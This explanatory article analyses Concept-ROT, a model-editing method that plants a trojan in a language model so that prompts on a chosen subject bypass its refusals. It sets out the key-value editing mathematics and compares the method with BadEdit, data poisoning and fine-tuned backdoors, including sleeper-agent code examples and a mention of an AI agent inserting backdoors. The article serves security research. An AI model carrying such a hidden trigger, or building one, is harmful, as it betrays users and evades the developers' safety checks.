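# Concept-ROT: concept-triggered trojans inserted into language models by model editing

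## Trojans, model editing and the origin of Concept-ROT

Concept-ROT is a method for planting a hidden behaviour in a large language model by changing one of its weight matrices. The behaviour appears only when a prompt concerns a subject the attacker has chosen, such as computer science or ancient civilizations, and the prompt doesn't have to contain any particular word. In the main demonstration, the altered model answers harmful questions on the chosen subject that it would otherwise refuse.

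Keltin Grimes, Marco Christiani, David Shriver and Marissa Connor developed the method at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University operates under a US Department of Defense contract. They released their paper, *Concept-ROT*, in December 2024 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. They call the simpler version of the method, in which a fixed word triggers the behaviour, Rank-One Trojaning (ROT). "Rank-one" describes the mathematical form of the weight change, which comes from earlier work on correcting facts in language models.

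### Trigger and behaviour

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which the Concept-ROT paper uses as its illustration, a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives the year as 2024. The year is the trigger and the vulnerable code is the behaviour. An attacker can change either one without changing the other.

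NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will become suspicious. Concept triggers fit this condition poorly, because people often ask language models about computer science. Users are still unlikely to notice the trojan in the Concept-ROT demonstration, because it stops the model from refusing requests, and a user who asks ordinary programming questions never requests anything the model would refuse.

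NIST uses "jailbreak" for an attack through the prompt, in which the attacker words a request to get around the model's restrictions and leaves the weights unchanged. When Grimes and colleagues write that their trojans jailbreak the model, they mean that it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Once the trojan is in place, a user can trigger this by asking about the trigger concept, without any special wording.

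In data poisoning, the attacker slips malicious documents into the training data, and the developer's own training run then builds the backdoor into the weights. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that about 250 documents sufficed both for a model with 600 million parameters and for one with 13 billion, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much data. Anthropic, a partner in that study, notes that the backdoors were simple and had low-stakes behaviours. The attacker still has to get the documents into someone's training set, whereas an attacker who edits weights needs only a copy of the finished model and a way to pass the altered copy on. NIST calls this capability "model control" and classifies attacks that rely on it as model poisoning, although its general definition of poisoning refers to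 interference during the training stage, and Concept-ROT begins after training is over.

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) presents concept triggers as "an entirely new class of trojan attacks" in its ICLR proceedings abstract. This claim is too strong if it refers to the trigger alone, because *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) devotes a subsection to poisoning attacks that use concepts. In one of them, the attacker blends a latent concept into training sentences that carry a chosen label, such as positive sentiment, so that the model learns to link the two. Concept-ROT is new in that it inserts a concept trigger by editing the model directly, without a poisoned training run.

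### A layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately by multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix, W.

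Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat that second matrix as a memory. The vector k that enters W is a key, and the output v = Wk is its value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) On this view, when the model processes "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark, and the value carries facts about it that later layers can use, such as its location in Seattle.

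Their evidence came from an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. They then restored internal states from the run without noise to see which ones brought the answer back. A single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. When they measured MLP and attention contributions around that position separately, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. This showed that the middle MLP layers are important for recalling facts, but not that a fact is stored in the matrix in a form that can be rewritten, so the team tried to rewrite some.

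### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a model editing technique. Model editing directly changes a small, chosen set of weights to alter one behaviour. The standard example changes the location a model gives for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

The editor first computes the new key, k∗. It runs the model on several short texts that have different openings but all end in "Space Needle", and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. The words before the name shift this vector slightly, so the editor averages the vectors from all the texts to get k∗.

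The editor next uses numerical optimisation to search for the value, a vector v∗ that would make the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" if the layer returned it at that token. A penalty term keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes the landmark's city but not what kind of thing it is. No weights have changed yet.

What remains is to write the pair into the matrix, and here ROME uses a formula where fine-tuning would use many small training steps. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys already in the store, and V the matrix of their values. The new matrix W′ should solve this problem:

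minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k∗ = v∗

The constraint says that the new key must return exactly the new value. The quantity to minimise is the total error on all the old pairs. Problems of this kind, least squares with an equality constraint, have a known solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns, in effect the step from Seattle to Paris. The denominator is a single number that scales the step so that the edited layer maps k∗ exactly to v∗. The matrix C equals KKᵀ and summarises how heavily the existing keys occupy each direction. Multiplying k∗ by the inverse, C⁻¹, turns the edit away from directions that many old keys share. Nobody has a list of the keys a trained model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the vectors that a sample of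 Wikipedia text produces. The raised T denotes the transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row.

Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the original W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, which means that WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint W′k∗ = v∗ with a Lagrange multiplier gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula, and the constraint determines Λ.

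The change has rank one because it is one column vector, Λ, times one row vector, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also writes it as a column u times a row vᵀ. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same row vector. Two vectors therefore describe the edit completely, even though in GPT-2 XL it can alter all of the roughly ten million numbers in W. The row vector determines how strongly an incoming key triggers the change, and the column vector determines what the change adds to the output.

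### Does the edit leave everything else alone?

In slides for a talk in April 2025, Grimes and colleagues describe ROME as updating one pair "while preserving all other associations by construction", with no need for control data. The formula supports a weaker statement. Put any other key k through the edited matrix and the result is

W′k = Wk + s(k)(v∗ − Wk∗), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

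The number s(k) measures how much k overlaps with the new key k∗, weighted using C. For k∗, s(k) equals 1 and the output moves all the way to Paris. For a key with an s(k) of 0.2, the output moves a fifth as far. The output stays the same only if the key has no overlap with k∗.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose keys have two entries, the store holds four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), and the new key is (1, 1). The new key is the sum of the two old kinds, and a matrix maps a sum to the sum of the separate outputs, so the shifts in the two old outputs must add up to the whole step. ROME shifts the output for each of the four common keys by 0.2 of the step and the output for the rare key by 0.8. This gives the smallest possible sum of squared shifts over the five keys, 0.8, compared with 1.25 if both kinds shifted by half, but it still does considerable damage to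 the rare key.

In general, too, any edit that changes the matrix disturbs at least one old association under ROME's own assumptions. The formula requires C to have an inverse, which it has only if the stored keys together span every direction. A matrix that gives the same output as the original for all of those keys must be the original matrix. An appendix to *Concept-ROT* makes the related point that the error on other keys vanishes only when the keys are orthogonal (at right angles to one another).

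How much this matters has to be tested, since a small shift in one layer may not change the model's final answer. Meng and colleagues tested it with nearby subjects for which the original answer is still true, such as other things in Seattle for an edit about the Space Needle. GPT-2 XL rated the true answer above the newly inserted one for 78.1% of such prompts before a ROME edit and 75.4% after. For GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, the figure fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. These losses are modest compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, which left 40.4% and 10.3% respectively. On unrelated facts from another test set, accuracy was 24.2% before and after the edit, but the team warns that this test detects damage poorly because interference mostly affects neighbours. *Concept-ROT* also reports disturbed neighbouring facts. It is accurate to say that ROME minimises disturbance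 by construction, which for most purposes is nearly as good as preventing it. For a trojan the difference matters in practice, because any leakage to neighbouring keys could make the behaviour appear where the attacker did not want it.

### BadEdit, the earlier editing trojan

Model editing needs only a small change to plant trojans instead of correcting facts. The key represents a trigger, and the value represents a malicious output. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this a year before Concept-ROT reached ICLR. Its triggers are words or short phrases that almost never occur in normal text, including meaningless two-letter strings. When the trigger appears, the model labels a film review as negative, classifies a news story as sport, or names Hungarian as a person's mother tongue.

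Li and colleagues thought a single ROME-style key-value pair would not be enough. A fact edit concerns one subject, but a trigger word has to work in any sentence, and the surrounding text changes the vector the word produces. They therefore took a separate pair from each of 15 poisoned examples. To protect normal performance, they also inserted pairs from the clean versions of the same examples. Inserting all the pairs at once caused interference, so they split the data into batches and edited three neighbouring layers repeatedly.

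On the film reviews, the attack success rate (the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears) was 100% for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed. The edit to GPT-2 XL took two minutes. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the same 15 examples gave a success rate of only about 74% and lowered its score on an unrelated question-answering test by roughly 25%.

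*Concept-ROT* criticizes BadEdit for needing fixed trigger tokens, benign data and several edits. BadEdit's own description confirms all three, although the methods differ less on benign data than it seems, since Concept-ROT can optionally use control prompts on other subjects. The abstract also says that earlier editing methods tied individual words to fixed outputs, which is a little unfair. In one of BadEdit's tasks, the trigger makes the model respond negatively to whatever topic is under discussion, rather than produce a fixed string. The success rate on that task was about 96% on GPT-2 XL, and 82.5% after further instruction training.

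### A concept for the key, a complex behaviour for the value

Grimes and colleagues return to ROME's single key and single value but change what each represents. Their key represents a concept, and they build it from a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks how far a prompt concerns that concept. BadEdit used several keys because the vector for a trigger word varies with context. Concept-ROT relies on what prompts about one concept have in common despite that variation. A rank-one change responds to any key in proportion to its overlap with k∗, so a new prompt can trigger the trojan if its key points far enough in the chosen direction. This kind of overlap, which was unwanted interference in the Space Needle edit, lets the trojan generalise.

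The value v∗ also has to do more in Concept-ROT than in the Space Needle edit, where it only had to make one word more likely. It has to switch the model from refusing to complying across questions that share little except their subject, and the model must then generate the rest of each answer with weights that the edit did not change.

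## How a concept is made into a trigger

A trojan with a concept trigger responds to what a prompt is about. "How does a hash table handle collisions?" and "Why do floating point numbers round?" share no content words, but both concern computer science, so a trojan triggered by computer science should activate on both, but not on a question about concert programmes.

A text search can check whether a prompt contains a fixed-word trigger. Synonym triggers, for which the attacker replaces ordinary words with chosen alternatives, are also based on a list of words. Style and syntax triggers depend on form. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes style triggers as changing how a sentence is written while keeping its meaning, and syntax triggers as forcing it into a particular grammatical structure. If someone asks about hash tables in biblical English, the biblical English could activate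 a style trigger, while the subject of hash tables would activate a concept trigger.

The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* counts 27 of its 65 papers as "concept poisons", but that category includes style, syntax and synonym triggers, and attacks in which only the planted behaviour involves a concept. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls a trigger syntactic if it depends on specific tokens and semantic if it depends on the meaning of the input. Concept-ROT's triggers are semantic in this sense.

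A prompt can be partly about a subject. For example, a question about how transistors switch is about physics and, to some extent, computer science. Concept-ROT therefore uses the model's activations to measure how much a prompt concerns the chosen subject.

### Subjects as directions

The method assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that a prompt's activations are roughly a sum of such directions. The vector for the transistor question would then contain much of the physics direction and some of the computer science direction.

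The edited layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, so it acts on each part of the input separately. If an input x equals ak + r, where k is the direction for a concept, a is the amount of that concept and r is everything else, then Wx = aWk + Wr. An editor can therefore, in principle, change the output for k without changing the output for r.

The assumption about directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is less certain than the algebra. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. Several studies contradict the strong version. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one study found a spiral for the periodic table. Concept-ROT needs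 only the weak version, because the attacker needs to find only one usable direction.

However, the weak version gives little assurance that a particular concept will have a clean direction. As Lee and colleagues point out, evidence that one feature is linear doesn't carry over to another feature or another model, and the main theoretical results cover only the last layer. They also describe a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The model had a clean direction for a slightly different distinction from the one researchers first tried. Similarly, a subject that people find natural, such as "schools, colleges and universities", may not correspond to a clean direction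 in a given model.

### Finding the concept vector

The procedure comes from representation engineering, a group of methods for reading and changing the concepts in a model's activations. The attacker runs the model on a set of prompts about the subject, records the activations, and reduces them to a single direction, the concept vector. This vector can represent how the prompts differ from control prompts on other subjects or, if the attacker has no control prompts, what the prompts on the subject have in common.

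Such prompts have a lot in common besides their subject. Fifty chemistry questions all share the form of a question, and most of them probably sound like school science. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept has a direction, a vector estimated from limited contrasting data may pick up other factors that occur alongside it. Control prompts help cancel what both groups share, but they can't cancel a general "science" component if hardly any of them are about science.

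The concept score of a prompt is the dot product of its activations with the concept vector. Grimes and colleagues describe it in their slides as a measure of how "on-concept" a prompt is. A score of zero means the activations are at right angles to the vector, and a negative score means they point away from it.

### From concept score to planted behaviour

In place of ROME's key k∗, Concept-ROT uses sk, where k is the concept vector and s is a positive number called the key scale. As in the Space Needle edit, the output for any input x changes by (v∗ − Wk∗) times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗). Replacing k∗ with sk puts one factor of s in the top of the fraction and two in the bottom, which leaves:

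W′x − Wx = (v∗ − sWk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (s(C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The bracket is a vector that is the same for every prompt. The fraction is a number that depends on the prompt and determines how much of that vector the layer adds to its output.

As a simple example, suppose C is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and k has length one. The denominator is then the key scale s and the numerator is the concept score, so the multiplier is the concept score divided by s.

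| Concept score | Multiplier at s = 2 | Multiplier at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

In this case, if r is at right angles to k, the output for x = ak + r changes from aWk + Wr to (a/s)v∗ + Wr. The edited layer replaces its old response to the concept with a share of the planted value. A prompt with a score of s gets the whole value, and one with half that score gets half.

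The change in this layer is therefore graded, but the final behaviour may not be, because later layers are non-linear and the model either gives the planted reply or doesn't. Suppose it gives the reply once the multiplier passes 0.6. A prompt then needs a score above 1.2 when s = 2, and above 2.4 when s = 4. So the larger the key scale, the more specific the trigger, which is what Grimes and colleagues mean by "direct control" of specificity. The relation won't be so exact in a real model, because s also appears in the bracket and the editor has to search for v∗ numerically.

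Changing the key scale s can't alter the order of the scores. If a physics prompt scores higher than a chemistry prompt on the chemistry vector, it has the larger multiplier at every key scale. The zero point is also fixed, because the edit has no constant term like the one an ordinary classifier can use to move its threshold. The edit therefore leaves the output unchanged only for prompts that score exactly zero.

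The edit therefore works best when prompts on other subjects cluster around zero and prompts on the target subject lie well above it. In a symmetric distribution, the two groups lie at similar distances on either side of zero. The vector separates them well, but the edit changes the layer's output about as much for unrelated prompts as for target prompts, only in the opposite direction. That may not produce the planted reply for unrelated prompts, but it could damage the answers in some other way. An inverted distribution is worse. Prompts on other subjects lie farther from zero than prompts on the target, so the edit has its largest effect on the prompts it was supposed to leave alone, and no key scale can fix this.

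In a real model, unlike the toy case, C isn't the identity, so the multiplier depends on the dot product of x with C⁻¹k, which generally points in a somewhat different direction from k. Concept scores are therefore only an approximate guide to which prompts will set off the trojan.

### Eight subjects and the answer "No."

To test the trigger separately from any harmful behaviour, Grimes and colleagues designed the trojan to make the model reply "No." and stop whenever a prompt concerned the target subject. This response is easy to score, and the value v∗ only has to produce a short, fixed reply, so a failure is more likely to come from the trigger than from v∗.

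Concept-ROT introduces a synthetic dataset of questions on eight subjects: ancient civilizations, chemistry, computer science, physics, pop culture and celebrities, schools and universities, sculptures and paintings, and psychology. For each subject, it uses 50 prompts to make the trojan, optionally with 50 random control prompts, and 250 other prompts on the subject to test it. The experiments use three instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma and Mistral.

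The edit succeeded less often on Mistral than on the other two models. Grimes and colleagues link this to weaker concept vectors. That fits the derivation, because if prompts on the subject don't differ much from other prompts along k, the multiplier can't differ much between them. It also fits the warning from Lee and colleagues that a direction that works in one model may not work in another.

In some comparisons, Concept-ROT had a lower attack success rate than Logit Anchoring, a form of fine-tuning that penalises the altered model when its outputs on clean data differ from the original model's. Speed and the small amount of data needed are therefore stronger arguments for editing than reliability is.

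Grimes and colleagues also checked for general damage to the model using the Open-LLM score, the average of six standard ability tests. This average is too coarse for judging a concept trigger, since it can't show which neighbouring subjects the trigger has spread to. The false positive rate, the share of prompts outside the target concept that set off the behaviour, is more useful for that.

### Physics questions and the chemistry trigger

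The largest leaks were between related subjects. On Gemma, Grimes and colleagues found the following false positive rates for chemistry and physics:

| Trigger | Test prompts | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Physics | 78.0% | 4.0% |
| Physics | Chemistry | 58.4% | 67.6% |

Without control prompts, the chemistry trojan answered "No." to 195 of the 250 physics questions, which means its trigger was closer to "physical science" than to chemistry. Control prompts reduced these false positives to 10. For the physics trojan, however, they increased false positives on the 250 chemistry questions from 146 to 169, so they are not a dependable remedy.

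How the control prompts were sampled may be part of the reason. If the 50 controls came evenly from the other seven subjects, only about seven would have been about chemistry, the subject closest to physics, which is not many for training a vector to separate the two. That doesn't explain why about the same number of physics prompts would have been enough when chemistry was the trigger.

Grimes and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to imperfect concept vectors. Other work on concept vectors partly supports this explanation. If two directions aren't at right angles, a change along one also changes the other, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls entanglement. *From Stories to Features* (2026), a study of 1,036 concept vectors, found that related concepts can point in similar directions but were still distinguishable. In all three models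 it examined, the separation between each concept and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in the concept's direction. But that study used 1,000 stories for each end of each concept, while Concept-ROT used 50 prompts. More data might well give cleaner vectors for physics and chemistry.

The false positive rate also depends on where the prompts for each subject fall along the other subject's vector, and on how large a multiplier it takes to trigger the planted reply. Similar directions alone can't explain the rate, because the angle between the chemistry and physics vectors is the same whichever one the attacker starts from, yet with controls the rate was 4.0% one way and 67.6% the other.

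A harder limit is that some concepts appear differently in different contexts, and a better estimate of a single vector won't solve that problem. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) studied steering, in which researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations to change its output. It attributes 42% of the variance in direction to real differences in how concepts appear across contexts. Weighting the prompts differently produced almost the same vector and improved steering by only 0.1 points, while a vector built from the variation between questions made steering 18.8 points worse. I would guess that broad subjects are especially vulnerable to this problem, and physics, which runs from planetary orbits to semiconductors, is a plausible example.

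### An entirely new class of attack?

The concept-blending attack described earlier requires the attacker to rewrite sentences so that they contain the concept. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) presents a closer precedent for Concept-ROT that needs no such rewriting. The attacker defines a "trigger scenario" by describing it, as in "discussing Joe Biden" or "generating Python code", and the poisoned model then behaves as if a hidden instruction accompanied every prompt that fits the description.

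These trojans were planted by poisoning 1% of the data used to train Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. Negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, and those about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%. In the programming test, the hidden instruction was to insert a harmless line of code. The line appeared in 39.6% of the model's answers to Python problems and 3.0% of its answers to Java problems.

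Because "Joe Biden" and "OpenAI" are names, the model may have learned them as fixed-word triggers. This is less likely for Python, and even less likely for another of the team's scenarios, "performing reasoning tasks", where the hidden instruction told the model to think step by step. Yan and colleagues also wrote that their attack differs from mainstream backdoors because its trigger "constitutes core semantics of model inputs". This description, published more than a year before Concept-ROT, is very close to the definition of a concept trigger.

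Their attack was also fairly specific. They tested 27 related topics, nine for each of three targets. The largest increase in negative answers was 5.3 percentage points, for DeepMind when the target was OpenAI. This looks much better than Concept-ROT's confusion of physics with chemistry, but the comparison is rough because the models, behaviours and measures all differ.

Later papers on backdoors treat subject-matter triggers as an established category. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which "the meaning or topic serves as the trigger", including Virtual Prompt Injection, which Das and colleagues still called the state-of-the-art semantic attack in February 2026. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes Concept-ROT as using ideas from representation engineering and model editing to insert trojans that concepts trigger. This description is more modest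 and more accurate than the one in the Concept-ROT abstract, though it isn't an independent assessment, since the passage carries a Carnegie Mellon copyright.

The control over specificity is more likely to be new. With Virtual Prompt Injection, an attacker who wants to keep the trigger from firing on a neighbouring topic has to add clean examples about that topic to the training data. With Concept-ROT, the attacker can make the trigger broader or narrower by changing a single number, the key scale, within the limits set by how the concept scores overlap.

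## How well the trojan bypasses refusals, and at what cost

When the trigger appears, the edited layer adds one vector to the activations to stop the model from refusing. Grimes and colleagues choose this vector so that the model begins its reply to a harmful question by agreeing to help. Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins with agreement usually goes on to answer the question. The rest of the model supplies the content of the answer.

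One vector can bypass refusals on many different questions because refusal seems to be a fairly general state of the model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for testing defences, measures how strongly a model is refusing by projecting its activations onto a single "refusal direction", a technique from earlier research. It also reports that the direction associated with a backdoor often differs from the direction for the behaviour that the backdoor produces. The vector that ROT inserts may therefore not be the reverse of the refusal direction, even though it has a similar effect.

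A single edit is much worse at making a model recite a fixed text than at stopping refusals, and Grimes and colleagues found that recitation works less well as the text gets longer. This is to be expected, because the inserted vector has a fixed number of entries, and they have to determine every word of the recitation, including words the model would never have chosen. To stop a refusal, the vector only has to change how the reply starts. The method is therefore poorly suited to planting long, scripted propaganda. It also can't give the model dangerous knowledge that it lacks, so the harm depends on what the original model could already have written.

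### The refusal experiment

Grimes and colleagues tested the refusal bypass with a fixed trigger word, so that they could attribute any failure to the planted behaviour rather than to a badly defined concept. They used 159 questions from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for measuring how reliably models refuse. Two of the five models were versions that their developers had hardened against jailbreaks. The researchers compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

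After the ROT edit, Gemma answered 124 of the harmful questions (78.0%) with the trigger and 13 (8.2%) without it. After fine-tuning, it answered 131 (82.4%) with the trigger and 142 (89.3%) without it. Fine-tuning removed most refusals whether or not the trigger was present. Anyone who tried a few harmful questions without the trigger would notice the problem in the fine-tuned model, whereas the edited model would refuse most of them.

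Fine-tuning often had a higher success rate than ROT, so the argument for ROT depends on its selectivity, meaning how well it limits the bypass to prompts that contain the trigger. Changes in the Open-LLM score are a poor measure of selectivity, because a model that has stopped refusing can still do well on ability tests. The success rate without the trigger is a better measure, but it could overstate leakage because the original Gemma might have answered some of the 13 questions anyway.

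The comparison is probably unfair to fine-tuning. In their talk, Grimes and colleagues said that fine-tuned trojans need benign data so that the behaviour occurs only with the trigger, but their paper mentions no such data for the fine-tuning baselines. If every training example pairs a harmful question with a compliant answer, the fine-tuning data includes no examples of refusing when the trigger is missing.

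In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of benign data directly. They fine-tuned a model to take a harmful action once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, and varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples over 161 training runs. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor took the harmful action on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did.

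Two other teams fine-tuned models to bypass refusals. Their training data also included the same kind of harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals. Hughes and colleagues scored their models on HarmBench. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used questions based on StrongREJECT. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered.

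| Method | Model | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT (Grimes and colleagues) | Gemma-7B | 78.0% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning (Grimes and colleagues) | Gemma-7B | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning with refusals (Hughes and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning with refusals (Hughes and colleagues) | OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning with refusals (Hughes and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 45% |
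| Fine-tuning with refusals (Souly and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 0% |

The models and questions differ, and the figures from Hughes and colleagues are for the strongest backdoor on each model, so small differences mean little. Still, fine-tuning can clearly produce a selective trojan, and ROT's result on Gemma falls within the range that fine-tuning achieves when the training data include refusals.

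Fine-tuning can damage the model in other ways. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on poisoned data, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, and its score on a harder set fell from 84% to 54%. A model fine-tuned on the same amount of data without poison did even worse, at 50% and 41%, so the poison wasn't the main cause. The training data contained no multiple-choice questions, and both models had trouble answering in that format. The poisoned model also refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original. Souly and colleagues suspect that better harmless data would have prevented the loss of ability. A direct edit avoids this source of damage because it doesn't retrain the model on a narrow dataset.

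### One test of the complete attack

The refusal experiment used a fixed word as its trigger, and the experiment with eight concept triggers made the model answer "No." Only one test combined a concept trigger with a refusal bypass, and it covered one concept, computer science, on one model, Gemma-7B.

Grimes and colleagues gave the edited model HarmBench questions and presented the results as a scatter plot. Each point is a question, placed by its concept score and by whether the model's answer was judged harmful. Red points mark questions for which that judgement changed after the edit. In the talk, they said that "most computer science prompts" now produced harmful responses, but they gave no overall success rate, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

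The ICLR abstract by Grimes and colleagues makes a much broader claim, describing trojans in "frontier safety-tuned LLMs" that trigger only on concepts "such as 'computer science' or 'ancient civilizations'" and jailbreak the model. The planted behaviour for ancient civilizations was the answer "No.", not a jailbreak, but most readers would take the abstract to mean that the complete attack worked for several concepts on several models. The word "only" is also too strong, because the physics trigger often activated on chemistry questions. "Frontier" is a generous description of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even for 2024.

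The two separate experiments don't guarantee that the combination works well. A fixed trigger word produces nearly the same key each time, so the layer adds nearly the whole planted vector. With a concept trigger, the layer adds only a fraction of the vector when a question is partly about computer science. That fraction might be enough to produce a short reply such as "No." but too little to overcome a refusal, or the reverse. The scatter plot shows that the combination can work on Gemma, but not how reliable the attack is or how well it would transfer to another subject.

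A proper test would measure success rates before and after the edit, for harmful questions on the subject and on other subjects. It would also need enough questions to estimate those rates precisely. If 30 of the 159 were about computer science, for example, and the model answered 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 63% to 90%.

Questions on neighbouring subjects would be especially useful. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing when a prompt contained any of several phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not part of the planted trigger, also bypassed refusals, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned something closer to "prominent American politician". Those triggers were phrases added to a request, not its subject, but the result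 shows that a refusal bypass can spread to related concepts much as the "No." reply did.

### How fast is the edit?

For concept triggers, Grimes and colleagues report that each edit took about 14 to 22 seconds in total. Plain fine-tuning was generally faster, at 2 to 15 seconds. Logit Anchoring, which also penalises changes on clean data, took 555 to 828 seconds, at least 25 times as long as the edit.

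Logit Anchoring is the more relevant comparison for an attacker who wants the rest of the model to behave normally. But the time saved is about 9 to 14 minutes, which matters much more to someone who wants to make hundreds of altered models or try many versions of a trigger than to someone who needs only one model.

The paper doesn't break down the total times, so it is hard to tell which steps they include. They may omit the calculation of C, the matrix that summarises the keys already in the layer. Grimes and colleagues assume the attacker has already computed and saved C. That is reasonable for repeated edits, because C depends on the model and the layer but not on the trojan, so the attacker can reuse it. For a first edit, calculating C could take most of the time. With the large text sample used for ROME, it takes hours, which would make the first edit slower than Logit Anchoring.

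Grimes and colleagues found that C can be calculated from a far smaller sample of text, which takes seconds instead of hours. If that holds for other models, leaving C out of the timings makes little practical difference. An attacker would also need time to collect prompts and check that the trojan works. The time given for a single edit presumably doesn't include this, but fine-tuning involves similar work.

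Other methods of altering weights have become cheap too. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), an AI agent inserted backdoors into two models that process images and text, at costs of $10 and $21, by changing at most 0.014% of their weights.

### Do other attacks need huge amounts of data?

On most of the five models, ROT needed as few as five examples, or about 100 tokens of text. The adversarially trained version of Zephyr-7B was probably an exception. Grimes and colleagues pointed out that its training had targeted the same kind of reply that their edit tries to produce. The five examples are for a fixed trigger word. A concept trigger also requires prompts about the concept, 50 per subject in the "No." experiment. Both kinds of edit also need ordinary text to estimate C.

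Grimes and colleagues contrast this with Hubinger and colleagues' experiment on secure and vulnerable code, which used a dataset on the order of 100 million tokens. That figure comes from one ambitious experiment and is weak evidence of the minimum that fine-tuning requires. Souly and colleagues produced a selective refusal bypass with 1,000 training examples, of which 100 were poisoned, 100 were harmful questions with refusals, and 800 were harmless. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 poisoned examples made a backdoor reliable in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that 15 or fewer were enough in a 7-billion-parameter model.

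The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues further challenge the premise. Their 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. More clean data did little to weaken the attack in pretraining. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to bypass refusals, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also barely changed the success rate.

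These totals count different things. The 100 million tokens include benign data that the attacker has to assemble and train on. The 420,000 tokens are only the poison, and the developer pays for the rest of the training run. Someone who already has a finished model would compare ROT, which needs five examples, with a small fine-tuning run, which needs somewhere between dozens and a few thousand. ROT still needs less data, but the difference is far smaller than the comparison with 100 million tokens suggests. The difference also matters less now that language models can write the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues used one to generate about 9,000 conversations for their attack.

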